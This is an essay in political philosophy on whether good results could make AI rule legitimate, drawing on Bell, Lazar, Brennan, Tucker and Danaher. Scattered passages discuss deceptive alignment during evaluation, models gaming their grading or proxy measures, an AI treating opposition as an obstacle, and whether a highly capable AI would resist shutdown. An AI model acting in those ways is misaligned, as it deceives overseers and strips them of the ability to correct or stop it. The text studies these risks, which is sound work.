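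Caplan objected that majorities boss people around too. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed, and said that his question was a real one that sometimes has a satisfactory answer. He does not think fairness alone answers it, because tossing a coin is also fair. The quality of decisions therefore matters to him too, but only as part of a justification that reasonable people can accept.

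Estlund's argument depends on who counts as reasonable. If everyone does, a single objector can veto any government, including a democratic one. If only convinced democrats do, Estlund has assumed what he needs to prove. His argument is also weaker against a ruler with a long public record. If outside auditors had checked an AI's forecasts for 20 years and found almost no errors, it would be hard to reasonably doubt the AI's competence.

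An AI's priorities could not be tested the way a drug dose can, because no test shows whether a budget should favour pensioners or schoolchildren. Someone could trust all of the AI's forecasts and still reasonably reject how it used them.

### What good results answer

Lazar separates three questions about power: what it is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. The doctor's perfect record is an answer to the first question. The second covers whether she explains her orders and lets patients challenge them, and the third covers whether the patient chose her or the law appointed her.

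Good answers to two of the questions can leave the third open. Lazar's example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions about what users may post. He thinks the board's decisions are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it has power only because Facebook chose to create it. He makes a similar point about companies that train AI to follow human values. At best they improve what the AI does, but they still choose those values themselves.

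The third question still arises when nobody has to obey orders. Lazar imagines an online world, Pre-Emptopolis, whose software makes theft and assault impossible. Its residents have no duty to obey because they cannot disobey, but someone still decided which actions to rule out. An AI could govern partly this way, for instance by leaving an option off a benefits form, and theories about when people should follow orders would not cover that.

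Lazar argues that the right to govern must come from the people governed, through democratic procedures. He allows an exception for emergencies, when unaccountable power may be the only way to prevent something terrible. Such cases should be rare, and the exception does not apply if an accountable government could do the job without unreasonable sacrifice. He bases the democratic requirement on people's freedom from wrongful interference, their equality and their ability to shape their society together. Arneson would not accept that the last two matter apart from their results. The argument from results therefore succeeds only for someone who shares Arneson's view, and a ruler's good record is no evidence for that view.

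### What public support can still prove

Public support is good evidence about whether a government can last. Easton thought no government could expect to hold power if it depended mainly on the benefits it delivered, and that the most stable support comes from people who think it right to obey. Simmons thinks social scientists are right to study such attitudes because they help explain why people comply with the law. Engel cites research suggesting that the most important influence on compliance is how officials or courts have treated a person or someone close to them. An AI that made excellent decisions but treated people badly might therefore struggle to get them to obey.

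Support also has moral value, even if it creates no right to rule. Amanda Greene, in *Legitimacy without Liberalism* (2017), defends Weber's standard by arguing that a state can secure peaceful cooperation with little violence or intimidation when its people believe in it. A ruler who had the right to govern but no public support would have to use force or be ignored.

China and Singapore show that a government can keep wide support for decades without giving voters a realistic chance to replace it, so such a government need not collapse soon. There is no comparable record to show whether people would support an AI for that long.

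## Arguments for rule by the most able, applied to AI

Even if good results do not create a right to rule, they might be a reason to choose rulers differently. Some philosophers think countries should pick leaders for their ability and virtue, and that elections do this badly. A political meritocracy selects rulers for these qualities instead of by competitive election, and an epistocracy gives power to whoever is most likely to make correct decisions. A capable enough AI could look like the ideal ruler under either system.

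### Bell's case for selection by merit

The political theorist Daniel Bell is the best-known defender of political meritocracy. Bell (2018), in *Introduction to The China Model*, recommends elections at the local level, experiments at the levels in between and selection by merit at the top. In ChinaFile's *Is There a China Model?*, he argues that the method should change with the level because voters in a small community understand the issues and know the candidates' characters, whereas national issues are harder and mistakes there do more harm.

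Bell wants top leaders to have intelligence, social skills and a commitment to serving the public. He would seek these qualities through better exams, reviews by colleagues and more women in leadership. He bases his case against elections on four "tyrannies".

| Tyranny of | What goes wrong | Bell's remedy in theory | His existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority | Voters oppress minorities or back bad policies | Tests of voters' competence | Singapore's political system |
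| The minority | Rich groups block or buy policies | A citizens' body without wealthy elites | China's political system |
| The voting community | Voters' interests come before those of foreigners and future generations | An office that represents future generations | Singapore's president, who has a veto |
| Competitive individualists | Elections make social conflict worse | Decisions by consensus | China's political system |

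Singapore is an awkward example, because its voters elect both the government and the president.

Bell assumes that China's one-party system will last and asks how to improve it, without claiming that meritocracy always governs better. He sets aside arguments that voting is valuable in itself, partly because surveys suggest that East Asians value democracy for its consequences. The six-country experiment by Chu, Williamson and Yeung casts some doubt on that reading, since people in Japan and Thailand, as in the other countries, saw elections and civil liberties as the core of democracy.

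Bell admits that people outside the elite may not accept a meritocracy as legitimate, and thinks only more participation and some form of explicit consent can solve this. He suggests that China may eventually need a referendum on its system. According to Mang's *Political Meritocracy and Its Betrayal*, Bell would let that vote settle the matter for a fixed period, such as fifty years. A 17-year-old too young to vote would be 67 at the next referendum, so this is very weak authorization. Still, Bell's proposal means that even the leading defender of merit rule doesn't think good results can entirely replace authorization.

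### Mixed systems, weighted votes and AI rulers

The Confucian philosopher Bai Tongdong would keep more of electoral democracy. He proposes one elected chamber and another whose members qualify by examination or recommendation. Mang finds it unclear whether Bai would also have voters elect the head of government. An AI could in principle sit in the unelected chamber while voters still elected the other.

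The American philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy. As Rost explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Brennan thinks voters' incompetence justifies restricting political participation. One of his proposals, the "simulated oracle", would let everyone vote but would also quiz them on basic political facts and record details such as their age and income. Statisticians would then estimate how the public would have voted if everyone had known those facts.

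Suppose 60 percent of a town's voters rent their homes and 40 percent own them. Among voters who pass the quiz, 70 percent of renters and 40 percent of owners want a new tram line. The oracle calculates 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58 percent support, so the town builds the line even if only 45 percent of ballots favoured it. Whoever writes the quiz decides which facts matter, and well-informed renters may differ from other renters in ways the statisticians have not recorded.

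AI could take over politics in similar steps. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* starts with AI candidates for elected office, which would not get tired, would be hard to bribe and could draw on huge libraries of information. He doubts that a chatbot could negotiate, manage staff and sit on committees without supervision, but he was writing about rudimentary chatbots, and today's AI agents can do much more.

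Lechterman also considers the writer Jamie Susskind's idea of a "data democracy", in which a system uses citizens' purchases, searches and travel to infer what they want. But someone who scrolls through bad news until 2 a.m. may not value doing so. Citizens would also lose the public debate in which they test their preferences against other people's reasons.

Lechterman's most radical case is the "algocrat", an AI that rules by its own judgment of justice and the common good and treats citizens' preferences as only one consideration. He argues that anyone who values democracy only for its results would be morally obliged to hand power to an algocrat once it reliably governed better.

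*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025) argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to an AI that is more likely to be right than any human or group of humans. Replacing human rulers with such an AI weakens some of the main objections to meritocracy and epistocracy more than others.

### Whether anyone can test for virtue

Tiwald and Reid (2024), in *Meritocracy and the Tests of Virtue in Greek and Confucian Political Thought*, doubt that a large country can reliably select virtuous officials. Their evidence comes largely from Confucian thinkers who themselves wanted virtuous rulers. Confucius advised watching where a person feels at ease. A truly good person does not find goodness tiring, but faking it takes effort, so a pretender eventually stops. Only someone who has known the candidate for a long time can tell the two apart.

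Imperial China tried to select officials by ability on a large scale. From the late Han dynasty to the early Sui, roughly 200 to 600 CE, the state filled high offices largely on local recommendations, and a few powerful families came to hold most of them. Written exams became the main route to office under the Song dynasty (960–1279). The philosopher Zhu Xi, who had passed at 19 using evasive answers he learned from a monk, complained that the exams rewarded novelty and cleverness over understanding.

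Tiwald and Reid conclude that most methods of selecting for virtue are unlikely to work, cannot work in a large country, or already exist in democracies. The last group includes elections, the main method that Plato and Aristotle proposed.

The reviews by colleagues that Bell proposes come closest to what Confucius recommended, because colleagues see each other often. But they may also be rivals or allies. In *Author's Response* (2026), Bell replies to critics that the aim is to find officials of above-average virtue, not perfect ones. This standard is lower, but applying it still requires a way to tell who is above average.

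### Exams and a record in office for an AI

For an AI, training and evaluations take the place of education and exams, and Zhu Xi's complaint applies to them too. Developers reward a model for behaviour they can measure, as a stand-in for what they really want. Rost cites a formal result that a capable enough system can exploit such a stand-in. It would then score well without the qualities the score was supposed to measure.

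Testers can observe an AI far more closely than they can observe any official. They can give it the same case a thousand times with small changes, or run it on decisions whose outcomes they already know. But the Confucian test relies on people getting tired of pretending, which software does not do. Rost describes the risk of "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' goals during evaluation but pursues different ones in use. Looking inside the model might expose the deception, but current methods identify individual features rather than explain whole decisions.

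A record in office is a better test. In the Confucian classic *Mencius*, the legendary king Yao gives his successor, Shun, a long trial in lower posts before promoting him. A government could likewise start an AI on minor decisions. If the AI made 3,000 decisions without a serious abuse, the government could be 95 percent confident that the AI's rate of serious abuse was at most about one in a thousand (3 ÷ 3,000, by a standard statistical rule). At that rate, an AI that made a million decisions a year could still commit up to about 1,000 serious abuses annually.

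Even that limit assumes that the AI behaves the same way after the trial as during it, which a deceptive model would not do. An update might also change the AI's behaviour, so the record of one version may not hold for the next. A flaw in an AI could affect every office that uses it, rather than just one, as with a human official.

The objection about testing therefore still applies. Donahue's definition assumes that the AI has better judgment, but a real government would first have to establish that it does.

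### Capture by people who want power

Mang objects that authoritarian rulers can use the ideal of meritocracy to justify oppression. He draws on Isaiah Berlin's warning that dictators had misused the ideal of liberty. Pol Pot, for example, spoke of liberating Cambodians while around 1.5 million of them died under his rule. Self-interested rulers can claim merit to keep their privileges, and conscientious ones can silence critics because they believe those critics endanger good government. People without fair elections or courts may then react violently, which gives the rulers a reason for more repression.

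Mang also asks who has shared in China's success. The Three Gorges Dam displaced more than 1.4 million people, and the state has sent large numbers of Uyghurs to "re-education" camps. A high average income does not justify what happened to these people.

Bell wants China to have the rule of law and more freedom of speech, but concedes in his 2026 response that it is moving in the wrong direction. He blames American pressure, the return of Marxist ideology and an anti-corruption campaign that has made enemies of many officials. He expects a younger generation of leaders to be more open, but adds that a discussion like the one his response belongs to could not appear in mainland China.

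In 2013, the philosopher Chenyang Li and a co-author praised China's search for virtuous officials as the most sophisticated in history. In *China's Anti-corruption Calls for Reform* (2026), Li now calls the Communist Party's version of meritocracy a dead end. By the party's own count, it investigated 4.6 million cases between 2012 and 2022, including 207,000 involving party secretaries. The total partly reflects how hard investigators looked, and some cases may have been political, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system selects for virtue.

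Both sides complain about unfair comparisons. In *Which Political System Is Appropriate for China?* (2025), an exchange with his critic Zhang Qianfan, Bell accuses Zhang of comparing the worst of Chinese reality with the best that democracy could achieve. Mang thinks meritocrats do the reverse, and suggests comparing both systems at their worst.

The people who train an AI, own it or write its instructions could capture it too, and present their own wishes as the conclusions of a superior mind. An AI could also become Mang's conscientious oppressor, because if its goal were to raise public welfare, it might treat opposition as an obstacle. The worst captured AI ruler could be more dangerous than the worst corrupt elected government, which voters can at least remove.

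### When the public stops believing in its betters

Baldwin Wong, in *What's wrong with the idea of letting virtuous elites rule?*, thinks merit rule would be unstable even if the selection worked. People disagree about what government should do, so they also disagree about who is good at governing. Nearly everyone can see that Lionel Messi excels at football, but people don't agree in the same way about who excels at politics. Citizens who dislike the elite's priorities and cannot change them lose interest in public affairs. They riot when the government badly harms their interests, then become apathetic again.

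The British sociologist Michael Young imagined something similar in *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), the satire that popularised the word. As Huang Yushun recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Daniel A. Bell's Political Meritocracy* (2018), Young's new elite owes its position to intelligence, and the lower classes come to hate it more than they had hated the aristocracy and overthrow it in 2034.

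Bell sees part of this danger, noting that corruption threatens the legitimacy of a whole meritocracy because its leaders are supposed to be better than other people. Still, China's imperial bureaucracy lasted for more than two thousand years, although rebellions brought down several of the dynasties it served. Wong describes a real weakness, but it may take a very long time to bring a regime down.

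Rule by an AI could be more stable than rule by a human elite if the AI kept outperforming everyone on tasks whose results people could check. People would still disagree about priorities, but they might stop saying so. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who would feel qualified to resist a judgment that others regard as superintelligent. Under such a ruler, citizens' readiness to defer may be a greater danger than revolt.

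### The insult to equal status

Giving some citizens more power than others implies that those citizens are wiser or matter more. Many philosophers therefore value democracy as part of a society of equals, whatever its results. This is a strong objection to Brennan, because citizens who failed a political test would have to live among neighbours whose opinions officially counted for more.

Lechterman thinks the objection is much weaker against an algocrat. Nobody would doubt the AI's superior intellect, and it would not live among people as a member of a privileged class. All citizens would be equally powerless, so none would rank above another. If the objection is only about hierarchy among people, Donahue's claim seems right in this case.

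Rule by AI could still bring back the old inequality, because somebody would have to build and maintain the AI. If a company or a ministry could change the AI's goals, engineers or officials would be at the top. Rost also cites the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that people must be able to recognise that institutions treat them as equals. Citizens who could not follow the AI's reasoning might be unable to tell. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* argues that blind deference would damage people's self-respect, which depends partly on seeing their own claims as worth hearing. This harm could occur even if no human ranked above another.

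### Guardians and questions without answers

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the word "guardianship" for rule by people of superior knowledge. As Rost summarises Dahl's argument, guardians would need a degree of knowledge and virtue that is practically impossible to attain, and no identifiable group has shown that it has them. Rost points out that a superintelligent AI might have the required knowledge. It would then matter whether Dahl had found a limitation of human beings or a problem with guardianship itself.

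Virtue is difficult to test for, and the demand for knowledge may be impossible to meet in some cases if there is nothing to know. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, Innerarity (2023) rejects the assumption that better data or more computing power would let AI take charge of politics. He argues that political questions are not problems with answers to discover.

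If a city can afford either a care home or a swimming pool, an AI could forecast the cost of each, how many people would use it and how much longer they would live. More data would improve those forecasts but would not establish how much children's enjoyment of a pool matters compared with old people's comfort. People have to decide that together, and they may change their minds as they argue.

Andrew Nathan makes a similar objection to Bell, that meritocracy assumes decisions can be right or wrong. In *Facts and Values* (2015), Bell replies that some decisions are better than others, and that leaders should at least avoid disasters over climate change, war and economic growth. He is right about disasters, but ruling out the ten worst budgets does not show which of the others is best. His reply therefore supports giving experts a say in avoiding disasters more than it supports letting them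 rule.

Innerarity's argument is convincing for conflicts over values. But many political disputes are partly about facts, and an AI that settled the facts might resolve some of these disputes. His argument would also be weaker if it depended on what machines can't do, since AI's abilities keep growing.

### Whose values define "best"

Developers have to give an AI some priorities, or at least a way of forming them. Engel reports that leading AI models gave different answers to the same moral dilemmas. If so, models that are equally good at forecasting might still make different decisions, with one building the care home and another the pool. "The most able AI" may therefore not refer to a single ruler.

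Zhang raises the same problem about human merit when he asks whether the virtuous few or the people they serve should define it. He thinks elections are the best way to get good government, which would make democracy a way to select for merit rather than an alternative to it.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates two kinds of reasons for involving the public in choosing an AI's values, rather than leaving the choice to experts. The first is about results, since experts might choose values that worsen inequality or fail to serve the public good. The second is that experts might impose values on people who never agreed to them, which could be wrong even if the results were good.

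This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants AI's results to replace authorization. If voters choose the values and can revise them, the AI has some democratic authorization. If a company chooses them, the AI's competence doesn't answer Lazar's question about who holds the power.

### The sage ruler and Chinese AI policy

Confucian thinkers imagined a sage-king whose wisdom and virtue entitled him to rule. This idea could easily be extended to an AI, but recent work linking Confucianism to AI does not do so. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, use "Sage-King governance" to explain why the Chinese public accepts strong state leadership in technology. They argue that Chinese leaders present AI as a way to reach an ideal society, the "Great Union". In their account the state leads and AI is its instrument, so they describe Chinese policy and do not defend rule by AI.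 Such a broad cultural explanation is hard to separate from simpler ones, such as economic ambition and rivalry with the United States.

Bell, the most prominent advocate of rule by the most able, gives AI a supporting role and does not propose that it should rule. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Bell (2026) welcomes self-driving cars that leave families free to talk, and robot carers that give old people more time with loved ones. He suggests making the robots ugly so that nobody grows attached to them. He prefers human teachers to AI ones, and in his response to critics he wants states to keep some control over advanced technology.

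### What people would lose under a good AI ruler

Lechterman thinks that even if an AI passed every test, nobody captured it and its values were widely shared, its laws might still alienate citizens from their society. The laws might serve citizens' interests, but they would not come from citizens' own decisions. He is unsure how much this alienation matters, since many people might accept some of it in return for far less injustice.

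Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Citizens who campaign for years, change their neighbours' minds and vote to abolish forced labour can count the resulting just law as something they did together. If an AI abolished forced labour on its first day in power, the country would also have a just law, and individuals could still be kind or brave, but the citizens would not have corrected their country's wrong together.

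Improving the AI's performance doesn't answer this objection, because the AI's success is what leaves the people with nothing to achieve. But the labourers in the first country spent extra years in bondage while their fellow citizens worked towards their achievement, and few of the labourers would think it worth the wait. The objection is more persuasive where delay does less harm, or where an AI could advise and leave the decision to the public. Many democracies also only partly meet the standard it sets, since judges and officials make much of their moral progress for them.

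It is unclear how much people care about this kind of achievement. The Italian tax experiment provides little evidence on this, because choosing who receives a few tokens is hardly the kind of achievement Donahue means.

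## Whether AI can be held to account as human technocrats are

Democracies already let unelected people set interest rates, license medicines and strike down laws. Expertise is only a small part of what makes these people acceptable, so whether an AI should take over one of their jobs depends on more than whether it would do the job better.

### What makes a central bank acceptable

Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, writes in *Unelected Power* that central bankers have joined judges and generals as a third pillar of unelected power. He denies that their expertise justifies this power, because experts could publish advice and leave the decision to a politician.

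An independent central bank can promise low inflation and be believed. A government that has promised 2 percent inflation is tempted to cut interest rates before an election, because the cut creates jobs before the vote and raises prices only afterward. Firms and unions expect this, so they raise prices and wages straight away. Central bankers with secure jobs have no election to win, and missing the target damages their reputation.

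Tucker would delegate a task only if the public broadly agrees on the aim, politicians cannot credibly commit to it themselves, and the job involves no big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. Even then, he attaches conditions:

- Elected lawmakers set a clear target after public debate, and outsiders can check whether the bank meets it.
- A committee decides by one person, one vote, which spreads power and brings disagreements into the open.
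- Its members have secure terms, so a minister cannot sack them over an unpopular decision.
- The bank publishes how it intends to use its discretion and is open enough for parliament to question it.
- Courts can review its decisions, more strictly when basic rights are at stake.
- Parliament can amend or repeal the law that gave the bank its power.

Existing agencies often fall short of full accountability. Tucker calls banking supervision a "trust us" regime. Supervisors say they cannot publish what they know about a bank, so nobody can judge their work until the bank fails. He also thinks the European Central Bank should have consulted elected politicians before using its powers in ways nobody had foreseen.

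An AI would meet some of these conditions well. It has no election to win, so people might believe its commitment to a target more readily than a committee's. But that credibility depends on who can change the software. A finance minister who could order an update a month before an election would again be tempted to put votes ahead of the target, yet if nobody could order one, parliament would lose its power to change course. Central banks handle this conflict by keeping politicians out of the monthly decision while letting them change the law openly, and lawmakers could treat updates to an AI the same way.

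The ban on big choices is harder to overcome, because Tucker would keep taxes and social security away from unelected experts however good they are. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he also cautions that voters who are angry with a government can replace it without turning against the whole system, but they cannot vote out unelected officials. The central bank is therefore a poor precedent for an AI that governs, though it is a precedent for an AI with one narrow job.

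### A chain of appointment back to the voters

German constitutional law is stricter about who may hold power. All state authority comes from the people, so an "unbroken chain of legitimation" must connect them to whoever makes a binding decision. Becker's *The Principle of Democracy* describes two strands of this chain, one of appointments and one of laws.

Suppose a tax inspector orders a shop to pay €5,000. The head of the tax office appointed the inspector, a minister appointed the head, and the minister answers to a parliament that citizens elected. That parliament also passed the tax law the inspector applies. A detailed law that leaves little discretion can make up for a long chain of appointments, but neither the appointments nor the law can wholly replace the other.

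Parliament could bind an AI by law more tightly than it can bind any inspector. Appointment is harder, because the rule concerns individuals whom somebody puts in office. A minister could formally approve a system, but a court would have to decide whether approving software counts as appointing an official. The rule also covers internal work that prepares binding decisions, so limiting the AI to an advisory role might not avoid the problem.

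German courts do allow exceptions. Engel notes that private bodies may sometimes exercise state power, but only with an explicit justification such as superior expertise. In 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court let employees' representatives sit on the boards of two public water authorities, although no chain of appointment connected them to the voters. Parliament had set up the arrangement by statute, the employees held only a third of the seats, and other bodies supervised the boards' decisions. Becker thinks the court weakened the principle. By the court's reasoning, an AI with one vote on a supervised committee would be easier to defend than one that decides alone.

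### Openness, explanation and consequences

Accountability concerns what happens after someone is appointed to a position of power. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the person may face consequences.

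Publishing information is not enough for accountability, because perhaps nobody will examine it. The consequences of being held to account can be informal as well as legal. After allegations of nepotism, the former European commissioner Édith Cresson had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, but the bad publicity alone badly damaged her career.

The table applies these ideas to an AI that awards pensions.

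| | The AI system | Its developer | The official who deploys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Can log every decision, though the log may not reveal the cause | Knows how it trained the system, but may claim trade secrets | Can publish the contract, the rules and the error rate |
| Duty to explain | Can produce an explanation, which may not be the true one | Can explain the design, but often not a particular decision | Can justify using the system, but perhaps not what it decided |
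| Consequences | Correction, restriction or shutdown | Fines, damages, lost contracts | Reprimand or dismissal |

The developer, the official and the AI can each answer for a decision and still leave nobody responsible for it. Suppose the ministry's contract requires the AI to be right 99 percent of the time. It meets that standard, but it handles 500,000 claims a year and gets 5,000 of them wrong. If a woman who has wrongly lost her pension asks why, the developer can say it kept to its contract, the official can say the recommendation came from a system that is nearly always right, and the AI can give an explanation that may have little to do with what produced the decision.

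Lawmakers could close this gap by making the official answer for every decision, and some evidence suggests that people would prefer that. In an online experiment in China, 978 people read about an AI that calculates a welfare payment for staff to confirm. The researchers varied who had to answer for the system and who supervised it. People found the arrangement most legitimate when the officials who operate the AI had to answer for it, less so when its developers did, and least when the AI itself did. They preferred supervision by citizens to supervision by political leaders or experts.

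These preferences were weak. On a seven-point trust scale, officials scored only about 0.3 points higher than developers, and citizens scored less than 0.2 points higher than political leaders or experts. But nothing went wrong in the story, and people might care more after a real mistake. The researchers also excluded 578 of their 1,672 recruits for failing a check on who answered to whom, so about a third were confused or not reading closely.

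Making officials answerable is fair only if they can really overrule the AI. Otherwise they are just there to take the blame.

### What a sanction means for software

Tucker's design relies on central bankers caring what others think of them. It requires "a society capable of bestowing esteem", so that their self-regard depends on meeting the target. An AI may not care about esteem, office or money, and designing an institution on the assumption that it does would be rash.

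Sanctions have several purposes, though. The threat of dismissal makes a governor careful, and dismissal removes a bad one. Correction can serve both purposes more directly for an AI, because engineers can retrain the system, narrow its powers or restore an earlier version, which no parliament can do to a governor. But retraining does not compensate the woman who lost her pension, and an apology from software may mean little to her. She may want someone to lose money or standing over the mistake, and that has to be the developer, the official or the minister.

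In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. Developers can train an AI to admit mistakes and accept correction, which would give it something like the virtue. The mechanism exists only if an outside party can enforce correction when that training fails.

People may not be able to hold an AI to account if it is far more capable than they are. Rost considers how they might still be able to shut such a system down. It might value accepting correction, but people would first have to know that they had trained it successfully. Engineers might make it unable to resist, but nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. It might be too weak to resist, but that contradicts the assumption that it is so capable. Rost leaves open the possibility that the AI would conclude on its own that it governs better when people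 trust it, and accept control for that reason.

Some human rulers have given up power on time. In 458 BC Rome made Cincinnatus dictator to handle a military crisis, and he resigned after about sixteen days, although he could have stayed for six months. But he lived among people who expected him to leave and could punish him if he stayed.

With today's systems, the more likely obstacle is the kind of dependence that lowered trust in government in the British experiment. A ministry that has dismissed its pension officers cannot switch off the AI without stopping pension payments. Keeping enough trained staff to take over would cost money every year and would look wasteful as long as the AI worked well.

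### Danaher's argument from opacity

People might be able to switch off an AI and still have no idea how it reaches its decisions. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for government organised around computer algorithms, and makes a short argument against it:

1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
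3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers understand that the purpose is to save time and space, but nobody could keep track of all the items without the software.

Danaher argues that a state that uses force against people should let them examine and challenge the factors that count against them. He therefore rejects the view that taxpayers might need to know only an algorithm's purpose, such as picking out likely tax evaders. He accepts that programmers could in principle write systems that are easier to understand, but expects trade secrets, machine learning and layers of software written by different teams to make this very hard.

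Secrecy can cause the problem even when a system is simple. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when they sentence people. The court required warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from letting the score determine the sentence. Rost points out that COMPAS was a simple statistical model that people could have understood if its developer had not kept it secret.

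Slater (2025) argues in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that a people must authorize its important decisions, and cannot authorize a decision without being sufficiently informed about it. Similarly, an assistant who orders new furniture without permission wrongs her employer, even if he would have ordered the same furniture. On this view, an AI could draft a law, provided that someone could explain it to the community before a vote. This is a demanding standard, since few voters could explain the laws their parliaments pass now.

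Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies to Danaher that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of rulers' duties to the public and of the public's rights. A minister who hides her reasons for closing a hospital violates such duties. An algorithm does not seem to be bound by them in the relevant sense, so its opacity need not make its rule illegitimate. Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a different argument, not that such rule is legitimate.

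The reply is strongest if we consider the algorithm alone, but the people who chose to install it still have their own duties. A minister who may not hide her reasons should not be able to escape that duty by handing the decision to a machine that nobody understands. Lazar (2022) similarly argues that the powerful must be able to explain their decisions, including the computational tools they use, to the political community. Volkov's point would matter more if an AI had ruled for so long that no human was still responsible for it.

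### A kind master, and checks that fail together

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom gives a reason to want control over an AI even if it never makes a bad decision. A kind master may never hit his slave or give him an unwelcome order, but he could start tomorrow, and the slave could not stop him. Pettit calls this domination, and it exists whether or not the master ever uses his power. Citizens escape domination by their government only if they share control over it, so an AI that governed them and could not be overruled would dominate them even if its record were perfect.

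Lawmakers can change a central bank's mandate, and occasionally do. Rost argues that this kind of control has always rested on the unstated assumption that rulers and ruled understand roughly as much as each other. Members of parliament know less about money than the governor does, but their advisers can follow her testimony and anyone can look up the inflation rate. This keeps the checks on her independent of one another. A bank that publishes little may still have to answer questions in parliament, and a governor who answers them badly can lose her job.

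If an AI were far beyond human understanding, its overseers could not interpret its records, assess its explanations or tell when it deserved a sanction.

Suppose a court, a parliamentary committee and an auditor each miss one bad decision in ten. If they work independently, all three will miss only one bad decision in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all rely on the same technical report, and that report misses one in ten, all three will miss one in ten.

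Rost's argument concerns a superintelligent system whose reasoning people could not follow even with full access to it. It applies less to today's AI, because better tools might reveal much of what is now hidden. One could object that such a ruler was bound to fail a test drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability. Several AIs with different goals might check one another, though people would still need a way to tell which was right.

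### Who measures the results

An inflation target is a good check on a central bank partly because a separate statistics office usually collects the prices and calculates inflation. An AI tasked with raising public welfare would need a measure of welfare, and Rost sees a regress here. People need a good measure to judge the AI, but if the AI understands better than anyone how the measure relates to welfare, only the AI can tell whether the measure is good.

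The AI might also improve the figure without improving anything else. If its task were to shorten hospital waiting lists, it could make the referral form so difficult that fewer patients joined. In 2026 AI developers reported that some models had tried to game their grading during training. Human rulers do this too, as autocracies' inflated growth figures suggest.

It is therefore safer to give an AI tasks whose results people can check without its help. An auditor can easily find out whether a pension arrived on time, but it is much harder to judge whether a thirty-year plan for schools was better than the alternatives, because nobody will see how those would have turned out.

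### Where an AI is easier to check than a minister

Ministers make some of their decisions in conversations that nobody writes down, while an AI can record everything it receives and produces. An auditor could also rerun an applicant's case with a different surname to check whether her name had counted against her.

Danaher worries about opacity but takes these advantages seriously. Officials may have biases they are unaware of, and designers who look for bias in an algorithm may be able to reduce it. He therefore thinks simply resisting algorithms would be a mistake, because people would have to weigh the loss of understanding against better results and possibly fairer treatment.

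An AI is also easier to replace. It has no party and no allies in parliament, and a ministry could run a rival system beside it for a few months before choosing between them. But these advantages go to whoever holds the logs, runs the tests and has the right to change supplier, so the public gains little if that is the developer.

If parliament secures these powers by law and sets a clear target, an AI with a narrow task could be easier to hold to account than some agencies are now. The American energy regulator, for example, must by law ensure that utility charges are "just and reasonable", a target so vague that it is hard to prove the agency has missed it.
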